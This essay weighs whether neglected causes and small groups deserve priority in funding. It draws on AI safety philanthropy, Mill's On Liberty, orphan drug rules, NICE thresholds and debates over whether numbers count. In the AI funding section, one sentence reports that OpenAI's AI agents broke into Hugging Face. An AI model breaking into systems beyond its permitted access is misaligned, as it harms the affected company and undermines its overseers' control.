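The value of early money depends heavily on what it buys. If it pays for a study that someone else would have funded two years later, the field gets that study two years sooner. If it trains a researcher who can then supervise ten others, the field can use later money better, so the prospect of that money makes the training more valuable. Work that has to be finished before a law passes or a dangerous system comes into use is also worth more now, because later donors can't buy it.

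Kaufman's advice assumes that the large funders haven't already adjusted. A reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell can also anticipate the new money, and should spend sooner until a dollar does about as much good in one year as in the next. If they did that perfectly, a small donor would gain nothing by giving sooner. They probably can't, since nobody knew when Anthropic would go public or what its employees would fund.

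Donors also have a reason to wait that is specific to AI. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss paying AI systems to do charitable work once AI is advancing very rapidly. If AI can soon do a year of research for the price of a day's wages, a donor who waits will get far more research per dollar. But the research may come too late to affect how people build those systems.

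### Smaller concerns inside the field and outside it

If AI safety is no longer tiny, a donor who still wants to help a neglected concern could look for one within the field, because the new money is unlikely to spread evenly. According to Transformer, groups critical of the AI companies will probably get little from people who own shares in those companies. Its examples are PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and MIRI, one of the oldest AI safety organizations. American law also prevents private foundations from funding political campaigns and tightly restricts what they can do for lobbying groups, whereas individuals can give to both.

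These reasons for neglect have little to do with merit, so they are a more promising sign than a low headcount alone. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the AI safety projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last projects its main donor funds. The recommended projects are often ones the main donor is badly placed to fund. Coefficient Giving has an interest in attracting other donors, but it is also admitting that the last grants it makes with its own funding achieve less per dollar.

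The conference papers suggest other candidates, though less reliably, because research on AI welfare and on policy mostly appears elsewhere. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 are on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and only two are on the welfare of AI systems.

The group working on a risk can also be small because nobody is able to fund it. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work in China has almost no money, although the country has 539 billionaires and many talented people who want to do the work. Chinese charities must register and operate under the leadership of the Communist Party, which makes independent organizations hard to fund even for someone with the money. By headcount, independent work in China is one of the most neglected parts of AI safety, but a foreign donor may have no good way to help.

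The case for leaving the field is simpler. Suppose annual funding for AI safety grows from $500 million to $2.5 billion while work on solar storms still gets almost nothing. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar for AI safety does a fifth as much good as before. A donor who thought a dollar for AI safety did three times as much good as one for solar storms before the increase should now prefer solar storms.

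That reasoning holds the danger constant, but AI safety is attracting money partly because the danger has become easier to see. Stan describes how OpenAI had to bring in outside investigators after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If such incidents persuade a donor that the risk is five times as large as it seemed, or five times as tractable, that offsets the fivefold rise in funding, and the next dollar is worth as much as before. A donor who already expected such incidents has no grounds to raise the estimate, so the extra funding is a reason to consider other risks.

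## Whether being few gives a group a claim in fairness

So far, the reason for helping the thirty people who worry about solar storms has been that the next dollar might do the most good there. Someone could instead argue from justice that it is unfair for small groups to get nothing while large ones get plenty, so the thirty should come first even if the money would save somewhat more lives in a pandemic.

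### What Mill wanted for minority opinions

The classic argument for favoring a minority comes from the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill discusses opposed opinions about politics and practical life, such as support for property and support for equality. He writes that if either opinion deserves encouragement as well as toleration, it is the one in the minority at that time and place. That opinion represents "the neglected interests", the side of human well-being that is "in danger of obtaining less than its share".

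The chapter gives four reasons for letting people argue for unpopular opinions. The unpopular opinion may be true. If it is mostly false, it may still contain part of the truth that the popular opinion leaves out. Mill thought this was the most common case. Even if the popular opinion is the whole truth, people who never have to defend it will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. In time, they may also forget what it means, so it no longer affects how they behave.

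Mill's example is Rousseau, who praised the simple life when almost every educated person admired civilisation and modern science. Mill thought the educated majority was closer to the truth than Rousseau was. But Rousseau's writing contained the truths the majority lacked, so he added more than another admirer of science would have.

Mill's reasoning resembles diminishing returns, applied to arguments instead of money. The fifty-thousandth person to warn about pandemics probably repeats what others have said, while the thirty-first to warn about solar storms may say something new. His argument is therefore mostly about finding the truth. He brings in justice when he discusses insults. He thinks these do the most damage to people with unpopular views, who are usually "few and uninfluential" and whom hardly anyone else cares to defend. He wants public opinion, though not the law, to restrain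 attacks on these people more than attacks on the majority.

A foundation that agreed with Mill might invite the thirty to speak at a conference, pay one of them to write up the evidence, and ask an engineer to reply. It could reasonably give them far more time per person than it gives the 50,000 who worry about pandemics, since explaining a danger takes about the same time however many people believe in it.

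None of this entitles the thirty to a larger share of the budget. Two of Mill's four reasons for hearing a minority hold even if the minority is completely wrong, because arguing with mistaken people keeps everyone else alert. But spare transformers are a waste of money if solar storms can't damage the grid. Money is also harder to share than attention, since an audience can listen to both groups in an afternoon but a dollar spent on transformers can't also buy vaccines.

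The opposed opinions Mill describes also keep each other from going too far, as a party of order and a party of progress do. Fear of solar storms doesn't do this for fear of pandemics, since both fears can be justified. The thirty might still show that protection against storms gets "less than its share" of money, but their case would have to rest on the size of the danger and what money could do about it.

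### Equal treatment of groups or of people

Fairness may require giving every group the same amount, which would give members of smaller groups more money each. Suppose a foundation has $10 million to divide among the 50,000 people worried about pandemics, the 2,000 worried about a volcanic eruption and the 30 worried about solar storms. An equal split gives each group $3.3 million. That is about $67 for each person worried about pandemics and $111,000 for each person worried about solar storms, or almost 1,700 times as much. If the foundation gives the same amount per person instead, the solar storm group gets about $5,800 in total.

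Giving each group the same amount therefore gives their members very unequal amounts. It also rewards groups for splitting up, since two groups of 15 would get twice as much as one group of 30. Justice between people seems more basic than justice between groups, but even an equal amount per person is hard to defend, because worrying doesn't give people a right to money. If anyone has a claim to protection, it comes from what might happen to them.

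### Patients with rare diseases

A group has a better claim in fairness if it is small because few people have the problem, rather than because few worry about it. Suppose a drug costs $500 million to develop. A company can recover that by charging $50 to each of 10 million patients, but it would have to charge $500,000 each if there were only 1,000. It will usually choose to treat the common disease, even if the rare one is much worse.

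Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983 to change this. The law covers diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans, and it offers companies tax credits for clinical trials, research grants and seven years of exclusive sales. *Oliver Twisted Again* (Camposanto, 2026) explains that in February 2026 Congress limited the exclusive right to the particular use that regulators have approved. Kivo's *Half of newly developed drugs are the result of this 1983 Law* (2026) reports that fewer than 10 drugs for rare diseases reached the American market in the decade before the law. In 2024, 26 of the 50 new drugs that regulators approved were for rare diseases. Advances in genetics probably contributed to the increase too.

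The benefits have gone to some rare diseases much more than others. Seven of the ten that attracted the most projects and approvals are cancers, partly because companies can build on research into common cancers. By 2022, drugs developed under the law had won approval for 392 of the more than 6,000 diseases that count as rare. A rule that rewards work on any small group can therefore fail to help the most neglected ones.

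European lawmakers have drafted a reform that would give most drugs for rare diseases nine years of exclusive sales, and drugs for diseases with no existing treatment eleven, according to JD Supra. The extra two years depend on whether patients have any treatment, which is a more direct test of neglect than how many patients there are. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, expected the reform to pass in autumn 2026 and apply from 2028.

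In England, the agency NICE advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equivalent to a year in full health. In December 2025, NICE said its standard limit would become £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. For very rare diseases, the limit is £100,000, according to Drug Target Review's *Rare disease drugs get boost from new NICE guidelines*, and it can rise to £300,000 when a drug has very large benefits.

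Under NICE's *Highly specialised technologies* (2025), a drug qualifies for the higher limit only if no more than one person in 50,000 has the disease and no more than 300 people in England are eligible for the drug. The disease must also be lifelong and exceptionally burdensome, with no adequate treatment. By February 2026, NICE had recommended 33 of the 35 medicines it had assessed this way, as the health minister Zubir Ahmed told Parliament in *Rare Diseases* (2026).

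NICE acknowledges that each recommendation commits money that would probably produce more health for other patients in the NHS. It accepts this loss because it thinks that maximising health can lead to unfair results. If the NHS pays £100,000 for one QALY when it could have bought others for £35,000 each, it gives up almost three QALYs to gain one.

### Should rarity itself count?

McCabe, Claxton and Tsuchiya (2005), in *Orphan drugs and the NHS*, argue that being few shouldn't give a group a claim in fairness. They imagine two equally bad diseases with equally effective treatments. J affects one person in 10,000, and K affects one in 1,000. It would be wrong to deny treatment to someone with J just because J is rare. But suppose treatment costs £1,000 per person for J and £100 for K, and the budget is £1,000. The health service can then treat one person with J or ten people with K. If it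 chooses J, it values that patient's health ten times as highly as the health of each patient with K, only because K is more common.

McCabe and his co-authors also consider other reasons for special treatment. Many rare diseases are severe or have no alternative treatment, but the same is true of some common ones, and those patients would deserve the same consideration. Trials of drugs for rare diseases are often small, which makes the evidence weak. However, the usual methods already accept weaker evidence in these cases, because a mistaken decision affects fewer people.

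A patient with J could reply that the treatment costs more *because* J is rare, since the company has fewer people to charge. Refusing it because of its cost then looks like refusing it because J is rare. This is a fair complaint about how companies choose which drugs to develop, and the philosopher Monica Magalhaes takes it seriously in *Should rare diseases get special treatment?* (2021). But she points out that the market also neglects common tropical diseases, because most people who have them are poor. A treatment for a common disease may also be expensive because it is hard to make, and its patients can't control that any more than patients with J can control how rare J is.

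Sheehan (2005), in a letter about *Orphan drugs and the NHS*, agreed that rarity has no value in itself but objected that fairness involves more than cost-effectiveness. Magalhaes thinks severity is the missing consideration. She imagines that a fixed sum could cure everyone with a common disease or everyone with a rare one. If both are mild or both are severe, she sees no good reason to choose the rare one. If the common disease is severe and the rare one is mild, choosing the rare one seems plainly wrong. Helping the smaller group seems right only when its disease is severe and the other is mild, so severity explains the choice.

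Helping a small group also costs little in total, so refusing can seem mean. Wales agreed to pay for laronidase, a treatment for a rare inherited disease, partly because only two people there would be eligible. At the 2005 price of £311,000 per patient, treating both would cost £622,000 a year. But spending as much on each of 6,000 rare diseases would cost a health service about £3.7 billion a year. McCabe and his co-authors expected the number of rare diseases to grow as geneticists divided common ones into distinct types, and they warned that drug companies would take advantage of any special status. NICE tries to prevent this by excluding small subgroups of patients with common diseases.

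A citizens' panel that advises NICE raised a concern closer to Mill's, that patients with rare diseases may have less influence on decisions because they are so few. Magalhaes answers that this is a reason to make sure officials listen to these patients, but not a reason for officials to do what they ask. She adds that small groups may find it easier to organise, as Olson argued about business lobbies.

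### What the public thinks

Surveys have found little support for spending more on patients because their disease is rare, at least when the money has to come from other patients. *Societal views on orphan drugs* (Desser, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues, 2010) asked 1,547 Norwegians aged 40 to 67 to choose between two diseases that differed only in how common they were.

| Cost of treating the rare disease | Chose the rare disease | Chose the common disease | Had no preference |
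|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the common disease | 11% | about 24% | 65% |
| Four times as much | 7% | 45% | 47% |

The same people strongly agreed (4.5 out of 5 on average) that patients with rare diseases should have a right to treatment even if it costs more. They also agreed (3.9) that resources should produce the greatest possible health benefits. Many people seem to hold both principles until they have to choose between them.

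A later British survey found more sympathy for rare diseases (Bourke, Plumpton and Hughes, 2018, *Societal preferences for funding orphan drugs in the United Kingdom*). It divided 3,950 adults among several questionnaires. When costs and benefits were equal, 54% split the money equally, 32% favored patients with the rare disease and 14% favored patients with the common one. Support for the rare disease fell to 23% when its treatment cost ten times as much, and to 19% at twenty times. When funding the rare disease treatment would lengthen a waiting list, 43% gave priority to the waiting list and 34% to the rare disease.

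*Societal preferences for granting orphan drugs special status in reimbursement decisions* (2024) put less emphasis on who would lose. It asked 1,172 adults in the Netherlands to decide whether to pay for a drug for a rare disease when a similar drug for a common disease had failed the usual test of cost-effectiveness. About 36% always chose to pay, mostly because they thought everyone is entitled to good health care, and 17% always refused, mostly because they thought paying would be unfair to people with common diseases. The rest varied their answers from case to case, and were more likely to pay when the drug would improve patients' health considerably.

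Research funding may be different, because companies neglect rare diseases most at the research stage. *General public's understanding of rare diseases and their opinions on medical resource allocation in Japan* reports that 56% of the 11,019 people surveyed ranked rare diseases above common ones for government research money. A donor could consistently share that view and still oppose paying more per QALY for the resulting drugs.

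### Does equal concern ever favor the smaller group?

The philosopher John Taurek went further than most in defending the few. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagines someone with a limited supply of a life-saving drug. One person needs all of it to survive, and five others need only a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance.

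Taurek supposes that the one person, David, owns the drug. He thinks David could keep it because David values his own life more than the lives of five strangers and wrongs nobody by acting on that preference. If a friend of David's owned the drug, the friend could give it to him for the same sort of reason. Taurek doubts that these preferences would be enough to excuse David or his friend if five deaths were simply a worse outcome than one and there were a duty to prevent the worse outcome. He also denies that losses to different people add up to a larger loss, since each person, whether David or one of the five, stands to lose only one life.

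Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that people may be allowed to give their own lives extra weight, but that this doesn't show a stranger has no reason to save more people. He also thought that equal concern supports counting, because if each person's life matters equally, saving five matters more than saving one.

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), argues for saving the larger group without first adding lives together. If a rescuer can save only one of two people, they could fairly toss a coin. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, the newcomer can complain that the decision is the same as if they weren't there. To give their life any weight, the rescuer has to let it break the tie. Michael Otsuka objects that the newcomer breaks the tie only in combination with the person already on that side, so the argument does add their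 claims together.

Some philosophers prefer a weighted lottery, in which the rescuer draws one of the six names and saves everyone on that person's side.

| Rule | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Draw one of the six names | 17% | 83% | 4.3 |
| Save the larger group | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| Save the smaller group | 100% | 0% | 1 |

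Taurek's coin flip is the most generous of the first three rules to the lone person, and it gives them only a 50% chance. They would need a claim that the others lack, such as a worse disease, to get more. So even someone who rejects counting people has no reason to put the smaller group first just because it is smaller.

### Small groups in great danger

A small group can have a stronger claim when each of its members faces a much higher risk than other people do. Suppose one chemical gives 100 factory workers a 1% chance of dying, and another gives a million people a one-in-a-million chance. Each chemical would kill one person on average, but many people would protect the workers first because each of them is in much more danger.

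Williams and Brown (1991), in *Health and Safety Regulation of Small, High-Risk Subpopulations*, quote the principle that policymakers should have some concern for a small group at very high risk, even if the average risk is low. Williams and Brown, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, thought regulators were taking this principle too far. Several federal laws required standards strict enough to protect people unusually sensitive to a hazard. If regulators hold every such person's lifetime risk below one in a million, protecting ten people can cost as much as protecting ten million.

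Better tests keep revealing smaller and more sensitive groups. Regulators don't have the staff to write rules for all of them, so Williams and Brown expected the results to resemble a lottery, with large benefits for a few groups and costs for everyone else. They preferred to compare costs and benefits, and to inform adults who could avoid a danger themselves. But they criticised the usual way of counting benefits, which treats cutting someone's risk of death from 100% to 90% as no more valuable than cutting it from 20% to 10%.

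Other proposals from the period would have given small groups *less* protection. One treated a yearly risk of death below 1 in 100,000 as negligible in a population of 1,000, but set the limit at 1 in 10 million for the whole country. Each member of the small group could face up to 100 times as much risk before regulators acted. Another would have ignored groups of ten or fewer workers.

Looking at each person's risk prevents a group from losing protection because it is small, but doesn't give it extra protection for being small. If a million people each faced a 1% chance of dying, they would have at least as strong a claim as the 100 factory workers. A few hundred patients who depend on electric ventilators at home might have a claim to backup power during a solar storm based on the risk each of them faces, even if they had never heard of solar storms.

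### When a few people speak for everyone

Unlike patients with a rare disease, the thirty people who worry about solar storms face about the same harm as their neighbors, so they have no special claim to protection. If anyone has a claim, it is the 300 million people who use the grid.

A pandemic would threaten the same 300 million people. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a pandemic and a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a long blackout, and the budget can halve only one of these risks. Halving the pandemic risk saves 150,000 lives on average, and halving the blackout risk saves 15,000. Everyone, including the thirty, gets ten times the reduction in risk if the money goes to pandemics. Nobody has to give up their own safety for someone else's, so fairness gives no reason to choose solar storms.

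If money would reduce the blackout risk from solar storms more than it would reduce another risk, because so few people have worked on solar storms, everyone might be better off if the money went there. But then fairness and the ranking by impact lead to the same choice, and the size of the concerned group matters only as evidence of how much the money would achieve.

Even Taurek could accept this. He describes an island where a volcano threatens a large group at one end and a small group at the other, and the only rescue ship belongs to all of them. He allows the captain to sail to the larger group if the islanders would have agreed to that policy beforehand, when it gave each of them a better chance of rescue. People who share a risk are in the same position as the islanders beforehand, since nobody knows who will die in a pandemic or a blackout. Agreement would be harder to reach if storms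 mainly threatened people in the far north, who could object that the policy leaves them in much more danger than everyone else.

The thirty still have a claim to a hearing, and it is stronger because they speak for other people. If a foundation refuses to listen, the thirty lose little, but millions of people may go without protection they didn't know they needed. The claim is stronger still for groups that speak for animals or future generations, since these can't make their own case. But any thirty people can say they speak for everyone, so a fair hearing has to include asking for evidence.
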